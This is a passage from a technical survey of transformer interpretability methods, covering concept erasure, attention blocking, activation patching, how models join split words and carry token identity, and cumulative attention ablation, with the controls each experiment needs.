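If the eraser acts only at "or", the position of "po" still holds its own token, and an attention head can copy it to "or" again. If the eraser acts at every position, attention can only use information the erasers missed, but this can be substantial. When Zhang and colleagues applied LEACE at every position of their astronomy model, a single attention module still restored the erased property almost completely.

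Comparing the two versions helps to locate the source of the recovery. Suppose that, with attention open, accuracy returns to 0.80 after erasing at "or" alone but only to 0.35 after erasing everywhere. The 0.45 gap is then the part of the recovery that needed an intact copy at another position, provided the extra erasures did no general damage. With attention blocked, both versions must give exactly the same score, because "or" receives nothing from the positions that differ. A researcher can therefore check that the block works by confirming that the two scores match.

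The block described so far lets "or" attend to itself. Setting the attention output to zero also closes that route. If accuracy in the combined run stays at 0.20, the residual connection and the MLPs are enough for the small recovery. If it falls to 0.05, a head may have been moving a surviving trace into directions that the probe can read, or the later layers may have failed without their usual input. The run without an erasure helps distinguish these explanations, because general damage should lower its score of 0.85 too. Zeroing the output also broadens $C$ to cover everything that attention does, including rewriting a position's own information, whereas masking the other positions isolates what comes from them.

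### Grammatical number in BERT

Lasri and colleagues came closest to the combined test, using grammatical number, which has to pass from subject to verb. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", they replaced "goes" with a mask token and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". BERT can only succeed if the information that "boy" is singular reaches the masked position.

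They used iterative nullspace projection to erase grammatical number at either the noun or the hidden verb, one layer at a time. The table shows the resulting drop in accuracy on the agreement task, in percentage points. Layer 0 is the embedding.

| Layer of the erasure | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the noun | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
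| At the hidden verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Erasing number at the noun no longer affects BERT's agreement accuracy after layer 8, while erasing it at the verb begins to have an effect at layer 9. Lasri and colleagues conclude that number passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8. They also probed the verb's position in the layers after each erasure. When the probe still could not recover number, BERT's agreement accuracy also fell, which is good evidence that BERT uses the erased information.

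Erasing number at the verb is probably harmless for different reasons in early and later layers. In the first layers, the mask token has received little information about number, so there is little to erase. By about layer 7, a probe at the masked verb can read the number almost perfectly, yet erasing it after layer 7 or 8 does not reduce performance. Later layers must have restored it, either from another position or from a trace that the projection missed. Erasing number at the noun after layer 8 reduces performance by only 4 points. BERT therefore seems to hold the number in more than one place at that depth, so losing either copy does little harm. Erasing both copies at once would test this directly.

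In separate runs, Lasri and colleagues cut attention over ranges of layers. Cutting it in a single layer had almost no effect. Stopping the hidden verb from attending to the noun in layers 6 to 10 lowered accuracy by about 10 points, close to the largest drop that cutting this direct link could cause. Stopping every token from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, with the largest drop for layers 2 to 8. Most of the information about the noun's number therefore seems to reach the verb through other words.

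These cuts differ from the block in the four-run design. They removed attention only to the noun, so the verb could still get number information from any word that had received it earlier. They also set the attention weights to zero after the softmax, so the noun still influenced the remaining weights. Lasri and colleagues measured the effect on the agreement task but did not probe the verb again.

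The missing experiment would combine both interventions, for example by erasing grammatical number at the verb after layer 8 and then masking all of the verb's attention to other positions in layers 9 to 12. If agreement collapsed even though neither intervention did much harm alone, attention must have been restoring the number. If agreement survived, a non-linear trace at the verb would be the likelier source of the number information.

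The study also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. An eraser fitted on nouns had no effect on the hidden verb, and one fitted on verbs had no effect on the noun. The state at "po" may likewise store its own token in different directions from those the state at "or" uses for the previous token, so erasing at all positions requires a separate eraser for each kind of position.

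### Edits that later attention undoes

The effect of replacing information can be as short-lived as that of erasing it. In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) trained three-layer transformers to fill in hidden tokens on a grid. Each grid showed objects, which were fixed arrangements of tokens, on a plain background. While the model processed object A, they overwrote part of the hidden token's state with the corresponding part from object B. If the edit worked, the model filled in the token that B has in that place.

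After the last attention module, swapping 10 to 20 of the state's 64 numbers was enough if they were the ones a probe for object identity relied on most. With randomly chosen numbers, it took about 40. In earlier layers, editing the hidden token alone had a much weaker effect, but editing all of the object's tokens at the same stage made it considerably stronger. Ferry and colleagues describe the weaker effect as self-healing, in which later attention modules use the intact tokens to overwrite the edit. Where no attention module followed, editing the other tokens did not strengthen the effect, as expected, because nothing could carry the change to the hidden token.

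The result supports the idea that a copy of information at one position can undo an intervention at another. "Self-healing" may suggest a special response to damage, but the experiment doesn't require one, because the last attention module may write the object's identity to the hidden token in every run, edited or not. Blocking attention without any edit would show how much of this information the module normally supplies, but Ferry and colleagues never blocked attention. They also judged the edits by the model's predictions, so it is unclear how quickly a probe would have detected the original object again.

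In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) blocked attention and, in separate runs, restored hidden states. They studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model computes the option's score. The researchers paired each name with another option's description. A fine-tuned version of Laya then picked the option with the right name over the one with the right description in 66.9 percent of 320 questions.

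Masking each marker's attention to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 (counting from zero) cut this rate to 16.2 percent. Accuracy with the names in their original places stayed at about 90 percent. Masking the description instead raised the rate to 86.2 percent. The markers evidently take in information from both, and the name usually outweighs the description when they conflict.

Khan and colleagues also copied the markers' hidden states from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped ones. Copying them after layer 12 restored at most 4 percent of the lead that the correct description had lost. Copying after layer 16 restored 90 percent on the question types they had used to select components, and 70 percent on two other types. They attribute the failure at layer 12 to the markers attending to the swapped names again in layers 13 to 16, which undoes the effect of the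 copying.

Another explanation is that the markers had not yet received anything useful by layer 12, so copying their states repaired nothing. A probe could identify the name at the marker from the first layer on, but later layers may not use that early signal. Combining the two interventions would help test this explanation. If copying the states after layer 12 and then masking the names worked no better than masking alone, the early states probably contained nothing that the decision depends on.

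Khan and colleagues also tested an erasure, but it was too weak to be informative. Removing one probe direction from the markers left the error rate at 75.0 percent on held-out question types. It changed the score gap between the two competing options by 0.11 on average, less than the 0.20 from removing a random direction. The gap had a standard deviation of 18. They draw no conclusion from this test and recommend erasing a larger subspace.

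Another of their results shows why two interventions can reveal more than either alone. They trained another version of Laya on examples with shuffled or meaningless names, and it followed the misplaced name in only 11.2 percent of the questions. When they masked its attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate rose to 55.9 percent. The training had left the route from the names in place, but the descriptions normally outweighed it, so the low rate alone didn't show that the model had stopped using names.

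### Recovery between image patches

In their segmentation study, Wu and colleagues examine how a model recovers information lost within the model itself. A small network called an adapter converts the output of an image encoder into input for a language model. With all three image encoders they tested, linear probes for the kind of object in each patch scored lower after the adapter than before it. The scores then rose again over the early layers of the language model.

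The earlier masking test links this rise to attention between patches, since hiding wrongly labelled patches sped up the correction and hiding correctly labelled ones slowed it. General damage from masking should have slowed the correction in both cases, so the contrast helps rule out that explanation.

The study does not provide the numbers needed for the four-run calculation because it compares segmentation maps for selected images with known confusions and does not use erasure. The masks hide one class and leave the rest of the image visible, so information can still flow between patches and the argument from information theory does not apply. The masks also cover all layers at once, so they do not isolate any layer's contribution, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Frozen probes add some uncertainty because masking may change the form of the information as well as its amount.

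Another part of the study comes closer to the combined run. The language model's causal mask stops the first patch from attending to any other patch, so its later states depend only on its own adapter output and the fixed text before the image. Accuracy in the top row of patches, especially the top left corner, was low and did not improve across the layers. The loss at the adapter therefore seems to have persisted where a patch had no other patches to attend to.

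Wu and colleagues trained a second model, in which image patches can attend to each other in both directions, to test whether corner patches might just be harder to classify. Its probe accuracy on the first patch was 14.35 percentage points higher, and the advantage faded over the following patches. This supports the view that the recovery needs other patches. But the two models were trained separately, so part of the gain may come from other differences between them.

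| Study | Attention blocked | Information removed or changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasri and colleagues | Yes, measured by task accuracy | Erased at the noun or the verb, then probed | No |
| Ferry and colleagues | No | Replaced at one token or at all of an object's tokens | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Markers' states restored; erasure too weak | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, one class of patches at a time | Lost at the adapter, without intervention | Only roughly, at the first patch |
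| Zhang and colleagues | No | Erased at every position, then probed | No |

### Controls for the combined run

Erasing a subspace and blocking attention may each be harmless alone, but together they could disrupt the later layers. This would look just like a recovery that depends on attention, so the controls also need to be run in combination.

The researcher first has to fit a new probe at the same layer to confirm that the erasure worked. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, then removed the direction that a probe had found. In 58 of 60 cases, a new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. For example, if a state stores a value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first number, removing that number leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read the value perfectly. Because such an erasure leaves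 the value in place, a high score in the combined run would not be evidence that later layers recovered it.

Removing a random subspace of the same size as the erased one tests for general damage. Lasri and colleagues removed as many random directions from BERT as their erasers had removed. This lowered agreement accuracy by 3 to 6 points at the embedding layer and by at most 1 point in any later layer. Jiang made the same comparison on two small pretrained models. Repeated projection until new linear probes failed reduced their accuracy by 71 and 89 percent relative to normal, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3 percent.

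In the example with "po" and "or", suppose that after a random erasure the probe scores 0.89 with attention open and 0.80 with attention blocked. The same formula gives 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04 for this control, so about 0.51 of the original 0.55 would be specific to the erased information.

Matching the number of dimensions does not make the two erasures equally strong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that a random subspace with $k$ dimensions captures only about $k/d$ of the squared length of a hidden state with $d$ dimensions, or 0.2 percent for ten dimensions out of 5,120. A subspace that the model uses heavily can capture much more, so removing it changes the state more, whatever it encodes. The study also drew only one random subspace, so it did not measure how much the result varies between draws.

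Energy-matched controls deal with the difference in strength. Jiang removed random directions along which the states varied within 20 percent as much as along the probe's direction, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 percent in relative terms. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an energy-matched random erasure as the control for LEACE in BERT. In one of Jiang's models, however, the states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so removing the probe's direction could hardly have had an effect. Jiang interprets the removal of a single direction only when the states vary at least three times as much along it as along a random one.

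As another check, *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) fits an eraser to shuffled data, in which recordings are paired with the wrong target values. This eraser is fitted the same way as the real one but has no true relation to remove, so in the combined test it should leave the probe's score high both before and after the block.

Blocking attention needs its own control, in which the researcher masks positions that should not matter. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) does this for one head in a model that assigns codes to notes. The head attends to earlier mentions of a code similar to the correct one. Masking those mentions changed the model's preference between the two codes by a median of 0.25 nats, while masking the same number of tokens from mentions of other codes changed it by 0.00. In *Deneb-Vritra*, masking attention to the question, the text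 or the other options changed the error rate by at most 5.9 points, compared with about 50 points when attention to the names was masked. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) adds a comparison with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

For the combined test, this control erases the first token at "or" and then masks a few earlier positions while leaving "po" visible. Accuracy should return to nearly 0.80. If it stays low, the model may need undisturbed attention in general, and the low score in the original combined run is only weak evidence that the information came from "po".

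When the researcher suspects particular heads, a stricter control is to remove the same subspace from the output of an equal number of other heads. Suppose removing it from the suspected heads lowers the probe's accuracy by 0.30, while removing it from the others lowers accuracy by only 0.01. The subspace is the same both times, so the difference has to come from what the suspected heads write into it.

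A last source of error is the software. The probe and the eraser have to act on the same vector, and model libraries do not always make this easy. Jiang found that the last hidden state the library lists for Pythia-type models has already passed through the final normalisation, whereas an intervention on the last layer changes the state before that step. In Mamba, the library returns a layer's output separately from the stream it will be added to. Probing the stream alone reads one layer too early, and the resulting vector differs from the true one by 31 percent in the middle of the network and by more than 90 percent at either end. If the probe and the eraser act on different vectors, a measured recovery could come entirely from that mismatch.

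## Separating attention from MLPs when a preceding token's identity is passed on

Blocking attention can establish that information came from another position, but it reveals little about what the MLPs do with that information afterwards. Busigin and Pinter separated the contributions of attention and MLPs by comparing pairs of words that share one token, so that only the other token can cause a difference.

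### Scoring a split word

For Llama 2 7B, they collected 8,933 English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. The model reads each word once as a single token and once cut into two, with nothing before it except the marker that opens every text. The whole word then serves as a reference for the split one. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state of the whole word, both taken after the next-to-last layer:

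$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h^{(31)}_{\text{last piece}},\; h^{(31)}_{\text{whole word}}\big)$$

A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter avoid the final layer because it reshapes the state to predict the next token.

Canonicity matches the model's behaviour fairly well. In the fifth of splits with the highest scores, the model's top next-token prediction was the same as for the whole word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth. Where the word is split matters a lot. The model predicts much the same continuations after "ad" and "vanced" as after "advanced", but after "advance" and "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

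### Pairs that share a token

Each pair contains one split word that the model joins well and one that it joins badly. "Poor" ("po", "or") and "error" ("err", "or") share their last token. The MLPs at that position start from the same embedding in both runs, so any difference must come from what attention brings from "po" or "err". "Folder" ("fo", "lder") and "food" ("fo", "od") share their first token, so attention has the same earlier token to read, and the difference must come from the last token and what the model does with it.

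Busigin and Pinter patched one component's output at the last piece, from the successful run into the failed one. They then measured how similar the final state was to the successful word. If $c$ is this similarity,

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}.$$

| | Pairs sharing the last token | Pairs sharing the first token |
|---|---|---|
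| Example, with canonicity | po + or (0.91), err + or (0.48) | fo + lder (0.94), fo + od (0.51) |
| Number of pairs | 6,409 | 6,254 |
| Gap closed by the second layer's attention output | 53% | 1% |
| Gap closed by the most effective MLP output | 28% (third layer) | 53% (second layer) |

The study counts layers from zero, so it calls the second layer Layer 1. For pairs sharing the last token, the attention patch raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful run. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8 percent of the gap. The attention patch also increased how often the model's top next token matched that of the successful word, from 3.5 percent of cases to 27.6 percent.

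Attention also reads the previous token in ordinary text, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on pairs made from 1,000 two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap, compared with 50.8 percent for split words on the same measure. The second layer's attention therefore has a much larger effect on the final state when the two tokens form one word.

In pairs sharing the first token, the attention outputs could still have differed, because the last token determines the query and so affects where the heads attend. Busigin and Pinter found that the cosine similarity of the attention outputs within these pairs averaged 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens. The patch closed only 1 percent of the gap because it replaced the attention output with a nearly identical one.

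The MLP result for these pairs is harder to interpret because an MLP output from "folder" carries information about "lder", which the run on "food" lacks. The output could close part of the gap by supplying that last token, without having combined it with "fo". In the pairs that share a last token, however, the MLP outputs can differ only because of the first token, and patching them still closed up to 28 percent of the gap. The early MLP outputs therefore depend on both tokens. A more direct test would patch in the MLP output from another word that ends in "lder", such as "bolder", and see how much less of the gap it closes.

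### Why a shared token isolates more than an ablation

Zeroing the attention output at "or" would remove much more than the information about "po", including the position's attention to itself. Patching between "poor" and "error" leaves most of the output in place and changes the part that depends on the first token.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Patching the head's output into a run on two random words has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. If only "Nobel" has been replaced, the same patch restores "Prize". If only "Peace" has been replaced, the patch has no effect, because the head already copies "Nobel". The second and third cases correspond to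 the 53 percent and the 1 percent that Busigin and Pinter found for attention.

The 1 percent does not mean that "folder" can do without attention. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the reason for a simplified model whose components each add a number to a decision score. If a component contributes $a_S$ in the source run and $a_T$ in the target run, then

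$$\text{effect of patching} = a_S - a_T, \qquad \text{effect of ablation} = -a_T.$$

Patching does nothing when the contributions in the two runs are equal, however large they are. A component can also look decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. Suppose two components each contribute $-0.5$ in the target run and $+1$ in the source run, and the model changes its answer when the total rises above zero. The target's total is $-1$. Patching either component raises it to $0.5$ and changes the answer, while ablating either one raises it only to $-0.5$ and leaves the answer unchanged.

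Using a shared token isolates a source of information, but it does not separate a module's effect from the effects of the modules after it. As with ablation, the 53 percent attributed to attention includes the effects of whatever the MLPs computed from the patched signal.

The tokens in the two texts also have to line up by position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* points out that if one text has an extra word, patching by position gives each later token the activations of its neighbour. Busigin and Pinter avoid this by pairing words that split into the same number of tokens.

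They also ablated the MLPs. Zeroing the second layer's MLP output at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing the first layer's lowered it by a similar amount. Zeroing any MLP after the fourth layer left canonicity above 0.93. Even 0.78 is well above the average of 0.65 in the lowest fifth of splits, so the model still joined the words to some extent. Later components may have made up for part of the loss.

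Next, they multiplied the second layer's MLP output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly until the factor reached 1, its normal value, and then declined. They take this as evidence against the account in *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), in which MLPs retrieve whole words from an internal lexicon. The test does not really distinguish the two accounts, because the scaling acts on the MLP's finished output. Even if the MLP looked up a stored vector in an all-or-nothing step, halving its output would add half of that vector, so the hidden state would still change gradually with the factor.

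### What the heads deliver

Three of the 32 heads in the second layer account for most of the attention effect. Patching head 27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 percent. Patching all three closed 39 percent, more than the sum of those two results, so testing heads separately understates their combined effect.

Almost all of this effect came from the value vectors at the first piece. Patching the queries, keys or attention weights made hardly any difference. The heads evidently attend to "po" and "err" in much the same way but read different content from them. The attention weights still determine how much of that content arrives, but they barely differ between the two runs.

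The three heads write vectors that point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. For scale, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016. The combined strength of this signal still predicts fairly well which splits succeed, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

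"Folder" and "food" receive nearly the same attention output, yet the model joins only one of them, so this signal is not a general marker of success. Whether the model succeeds depends on how the MLPs combine the attention output, which varies with the first token, with the last token.

### Relays in longer words

In a word of three or more pieces, information about the first piece can also reach the last through the pieces between them. Busigin and Pinter tested this on pairs such as "anticipation" and "participation", which they split into "ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion" and "part", "ic", "ipa", "tion". The middle pieces are the same in both words, so any difference in their hidden states must come from information received from the first piece.

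The researchers therefore copied the middle states from the failed run into the successful one, one layer at a time, and measured canonicity at the last piece. Each middle position affected canonicity at only two or three layers, and this window began about one layer later for each step to the right. Replacing all the middle states at once lowered canonicity by up to 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words. The joint drop was 1.4 times the sum of the separate drops in four-piece words and 1.6 times in five-piece words, which suggests the middle positions can partly replace one another as relays.

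These figures probably understate the relay, because the last piece could still attend directly to the first. The middle positions could also attend to the first piece again in the layers after the replacement, since nothing blocked their attention.

It is also unclear what the middle pieces pass on. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Defragmenting Language Models* that models often join the pieces of a word step by step. One tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". They patched hidden states into a repetition prompt and could recover "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer, and "Layla" at the last piece in the fifth. They found such partial words in several languages, including English and Gujarati. A middle position in "anticipation" might therefore pass on something like "antic", which already combines two pieces, and the replacement test cannot distinguish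 this from a plain copy of "ant".

### The same two stages in twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In every model, attention first carried information from the earlier piece, and MLPs in the same or slightly later layers combined it with the last piece. The number of layers this took varied with how the models represent position. Rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, and ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Learned absolute encoding adds a trained vector for each position.

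The table gives results for patching the whole hidden state at the last piece, in two-piece words that share that piece.

| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed after the second layer | First layer after which 80% is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 52–83% | 2nd to 4th |
| ALiBi | 1 | 51% | 6th |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 2–26% | 6th to 11th |

GPT-J and GPT-Neo used the same training text and tokenizer. GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, closed 83 percent of the gap after the second layer, while GPT-Neo, which has learned positions, closed 4 percent. GPT-J is larger, but size does not explain the general pattern, since the smallest rotary model reached 74 percent and the largest learned-position model only 16 percent. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head can pick out the previous token more sharply when it has direct access to relative distance, but they have not tested this.

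A high percentage after the second layer means that the hidden state contains the information later layers need to join the word, not that the model has already joined it. In the Pythia models, for instance, a layer's MLP does not receive the output of that layer's attention, so the model can't join the word until at least the next layer.

All the patching experiments used isolated words. To check whether the early states look similar in running text, Busigin and Pinter took the average difference between the states of successful and failed splits after Llama's third layer and used this direction as a probe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe predicted success with a score of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.91 for different words in Wikipedia sentences. The early signs of success therefore also appear in running text, but this experiment did not test what attention and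 the MLPs do there.

### Words without a single token

Canonicity can be measured only for words that also have a whole-word token, which excludes the rare words, technical terms and names that tokenizers usually split. Llama 2 has a trained embedding for "poor", and its MLPs may have learned to move the representations of split versions towards it. The model has no such embedding for a word like "northeastern".

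Kaplan and colleagues used another method to study naturally split words. They took the hidden state at a word's last piece, inserted it into a prompt asking Llama 2 7B to repeat the word, and checked whether the model produced all the pieces. It did for 64 percent of the words when the state came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6 percent, it failed with states from every layer. The model may not form a single representation of each of these words, or it may form one that this prompt cannot bring out.

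The attention weights also fit the two-stage account. In 5,571 naturally split two-piece words, the last piece attended strongly to the first piece in the initial two or three layers, more than ordinary single-token words attended to the token before them. In later layers, its attention to the first piece fell by up to about 90 percent.

For their ablations, however, Kaplan and colleagues went back to single-token words that they had split themselves, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". At the last piece, they removed the MLP outputs that already resembled the whole word, which affected about 5 percent of layers. The share of words they could identify from the hidden state fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect. Some of this drop is expected, since removing vectors that resemble the word will make the state resemble it less. A second test, in which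 they split country names and asked for the capitals, avoids that problem. Accuracy fell from 88 to 41 percent when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name, and to 74 percent when they removed random ones.

The interventions therefore support the two stages only for words that also exist as single tokens. Researchers could extend the paired design to words that are naturally split by replacing canonicity with the repetition prompt. They would patch an attention output between two such words with the same ending, then check which word the model repeats.

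### Reading the first layer's attention from its weights

Patching shows what arrives at a position but not why a head attended to the earlier token. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) partly explain this for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Their main analysis examines the model's weights without running it on any text.

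In GPT-2's first layer, the input at position $t$ is a token embedding $e_t$ plus a position vector $p_t$, which normalisation divides by a number $\sigma_t$. After the researchers merge each head's query and key weights into a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, the score that position $t$ gives to position $j$ becomes

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{e_t W e_j^\top + p_t W p_j^\top + p_t W e_j^\top + e_t W p_j^\top}{\sigma_t \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}.$$

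The first term measures the affinity between two tokens regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues calculated it for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. For the current token "iens", head 7 gives its two highest affinities to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Across all current tokens, they measured how well each head's affinities identify the tokens that often come directly before the current one, again with 0.5 as chance. Head 7 scored 0.88, and the lowest score was 0.29. Head 7 also links "Korea" to "North" and "chloride" to "sodium", so it responds to common pairs of tokens, including but not limited to pieces of the same word.

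Of the two terms that contain only position vectors, one rises almost steadily towards the current position and the other rises and falls in waves. Together they concentrate attention on the last few tokens. Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with the model's attention on real text at position 500. The prediction was close for head 7 but not for head 1, which mostly attends to the current position because its affinity term strongly favours identical tokens.

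This analysis covers only where the heads of a single layer attend. It does not show that the information they collect affects later layers. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the state after the second layer closed only 2.3 percent of the gap. Attention can evidently favour related, nearby tokens from the first layer on even when the joined word builds up slowly.

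### Carrying a token's identity for later lookup

A model may also need a token's identity at the next position for a purpose other than forming a word. After reading "Anna Oslo", a model can complete a later "Anna" with "Oslo". To find "Oslo", the model has to match the later "Anna" with something at the position of "Oslo", so that position must hold information about the token before it. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "carrying" and tests it mainly in hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention layers with recurrent layers or layers that attend only to a short window.

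Their test changes "Anna" to another name and records what a layer adds to the hidden state at "Oslo". They scale this update to its normal size, patch it into the original run, and measure how far the score of "Oslo" falls relative to a competing answer. The patched position holds the same token in both runs, as in the pairs that share their last token. But the test replaces everything the layer adds, so it does not separate the layer's attention or recurrence from its MLP.

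To find out how later layers use the carried identity, Cheng and colleagues disrupted it and then restored one vector at a time inside the next full attention layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the disruption lowered the score difference by 1.44. Restoring the key vector at "Oslo" raised it by 1.42, while restoring the value vector there raised it by 0.03 and restoring the query vector at the later "Anna" raised it by 0.01. The next attention layer therefore uses the carried identity almost entirely to find the "Oslo" position. This is compatible with the importance of value vectors in split words, where the value vector at "po" brings the token's identity to "or", because the identity has already reached "Oslo" before this layer.

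In "Anna chose Oslo and Ben chose Rome", both cities follow "chose", so information about each name has to move two positions to reach its city. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it can move one position at a time. In small models trained for the purpose, they disrupted the earlier context, then restored the state at the intermediate token and either left the next step to the city open or blocked it. The table shows the score difference in favour of the correct answer.

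| Next step | Nothing restored | Intermediate state restored |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.68 | 5.60 |
| Blocked | −0.10 | −0.11 |

Restoring the intermediate state helped only if the path out of it was open, so in these models the information traveled through the intermediate position. This is stronger evidence for a relay than the replacements in split words, because it involves both changing the intermediate state and blocking the path out of it.

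In all three studies, a component that reads other positions brings in the preceding token's identity, and this transfer is separate from how the model later uses the identity. Kamoda and colleagues explain why some heads attend to the right token. Busigin and Pinter find that MLPs combine the transferred content with the local token. Cheng and colleagues find that, in one use, a later attention layer matches the transferred identity directly.

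The results agree less on timing. Llama 2 transfers the first piece of a split word mainly in its second layer, but in Qwen3.5-4B the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured passes from the 19th of 32 layers to the 20th. An early layer may finish supplying the information the model needs to recognise a word, while much later layers still carry the same kind of information for another purpose.

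## At what depth attention stops being needed

To find the depth at which a model has finished collecting information, researchers remove attention in every layer from a chosen one to the last, and vary the starting layer. Identifying the layer that moves one token's identity to another position is not enough, because attention in later layers may add more information.

### Removing attention from one layer to the end

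In cumulative attention ablation, the researcher sets every attention module's output to zero from layer $s$ on, at all positions. The residual connection and the MLPs keep working:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big) \qquad \text{for } \ell \ge s$$

With $s = 1$ the model has no attention at all. As $s$ increases, the model has more layers in which to collect information, and its accuracy may eventually return to normal. The smallest $s$ from which accuracy stays normal is the depth at which the model no longer needs attention.

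If the model still gives the answer with attention ablated from layer $s$ on, everything the answer needs from earlier tokens must have reached the last position by the end of layer $s-1$. The model predicts the next token from the last position, and from layer $s$ on, the state there depends only on that position's own state after layer $s-1$.

A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because zero ablation can cause general damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how a language model predicts the symbol ">" and splits each attention output into small components. In one layer, removing all the relevant components except one lowered the symbol's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. That component acts like a constant bias, and many later components probably depend on it to keep their inputs at the usual size.

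### Three-digit addition in Llama 3

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) applied cumulative ablation to the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, using prompts of the form "Calculate: 200+223 = " with sums between 200 and 999. Llama 3 has a single token for each of these numbers, so the model must produce the whole answer in one step. Without ablation, it gets about 99 percent right.

Accuracy changes abruptly depending on where the ablation starts. According to Yan's text, accuracy collapses when attention is removed starting at layer 16 or earlier, but stays essentially unchanged when the removal starts at layer 17 or later. The accompanying table puts the change one layer later, with accuracy near 0 percent when layers 17–32 lack attention and at least 99.9 percent when layers 18–32 do. The mismatch probably comes from counting layers from zero in one place and from one in the other. If layers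 are counted from one, the model would need attention up to and including layer 17.

A patching test gives the same boundary. Yan took two prompts with different sums and copied the last position's state from the first prompt's run into the second's. Up to layer 16, this never transferred the first prompt's answer, while copying the states of all the other positions transferred it about 99 percent of the time. From layer 17 on, copying the last position always transferred the answer and copying the others almost never did.

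The last position's state continues to change after that. Yan computed a direction for each possible sum of the two ones digits, separately for each value of the tens. At layer 17, the directions for a given ones sum were nearly identical across tens values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. By layer 28, the average had fallen to 0.41. A rotation fitted between the sets for two tens values realigned them. Directions learned for one tens value mostly failed to change the answer's ones digit in prompts with another tens value. They worked once rotated, but random rotations did not help. A frozen probe could therefore fail in these layers even though the ones digit is still encoded, because the encoding depends on the tens.

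Yan studied one model on one kind of problem. Answers of several tokens might give a different result, since information has to be gathered separately at each new token's position.

### Holding back information until the middle layers

Cumulative ablation finds the last layer whose attention matters, but not the first. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the first by delaying the transfer of information as long as possible while the model still answered correctly. They used sums such as "42 + 20 + 15 = ", with operands from 0 to 100.

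Their method, context-aware mean ablation, replaces a position's state after $w$ layers with its average over many prompts that have the same token in that place:

$$\tilde{h}_t^{(w)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h_t^{(w)} \,\big|\, x_t\,\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. For "20" in the example, the average covers prompts of the form "A + 20 + C = " with random values of A and C. Suppose one number in the state encodes the token itself, another encodes the first operand, and a third marks the token as part of a sum. The average keeps the numbers for the token and the sum, but sets the number for the first operand to the same typical value in every prompt. Ordinary mean ablation would also erase the information that the token is "20".

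The replacement therefore removes the information that attention has brought in about the other operands and keeps the general effect of the context. The last position loses the most. Its own token is the same in every prompt, so after the replacement its state contains nothing about any of the three numbers.

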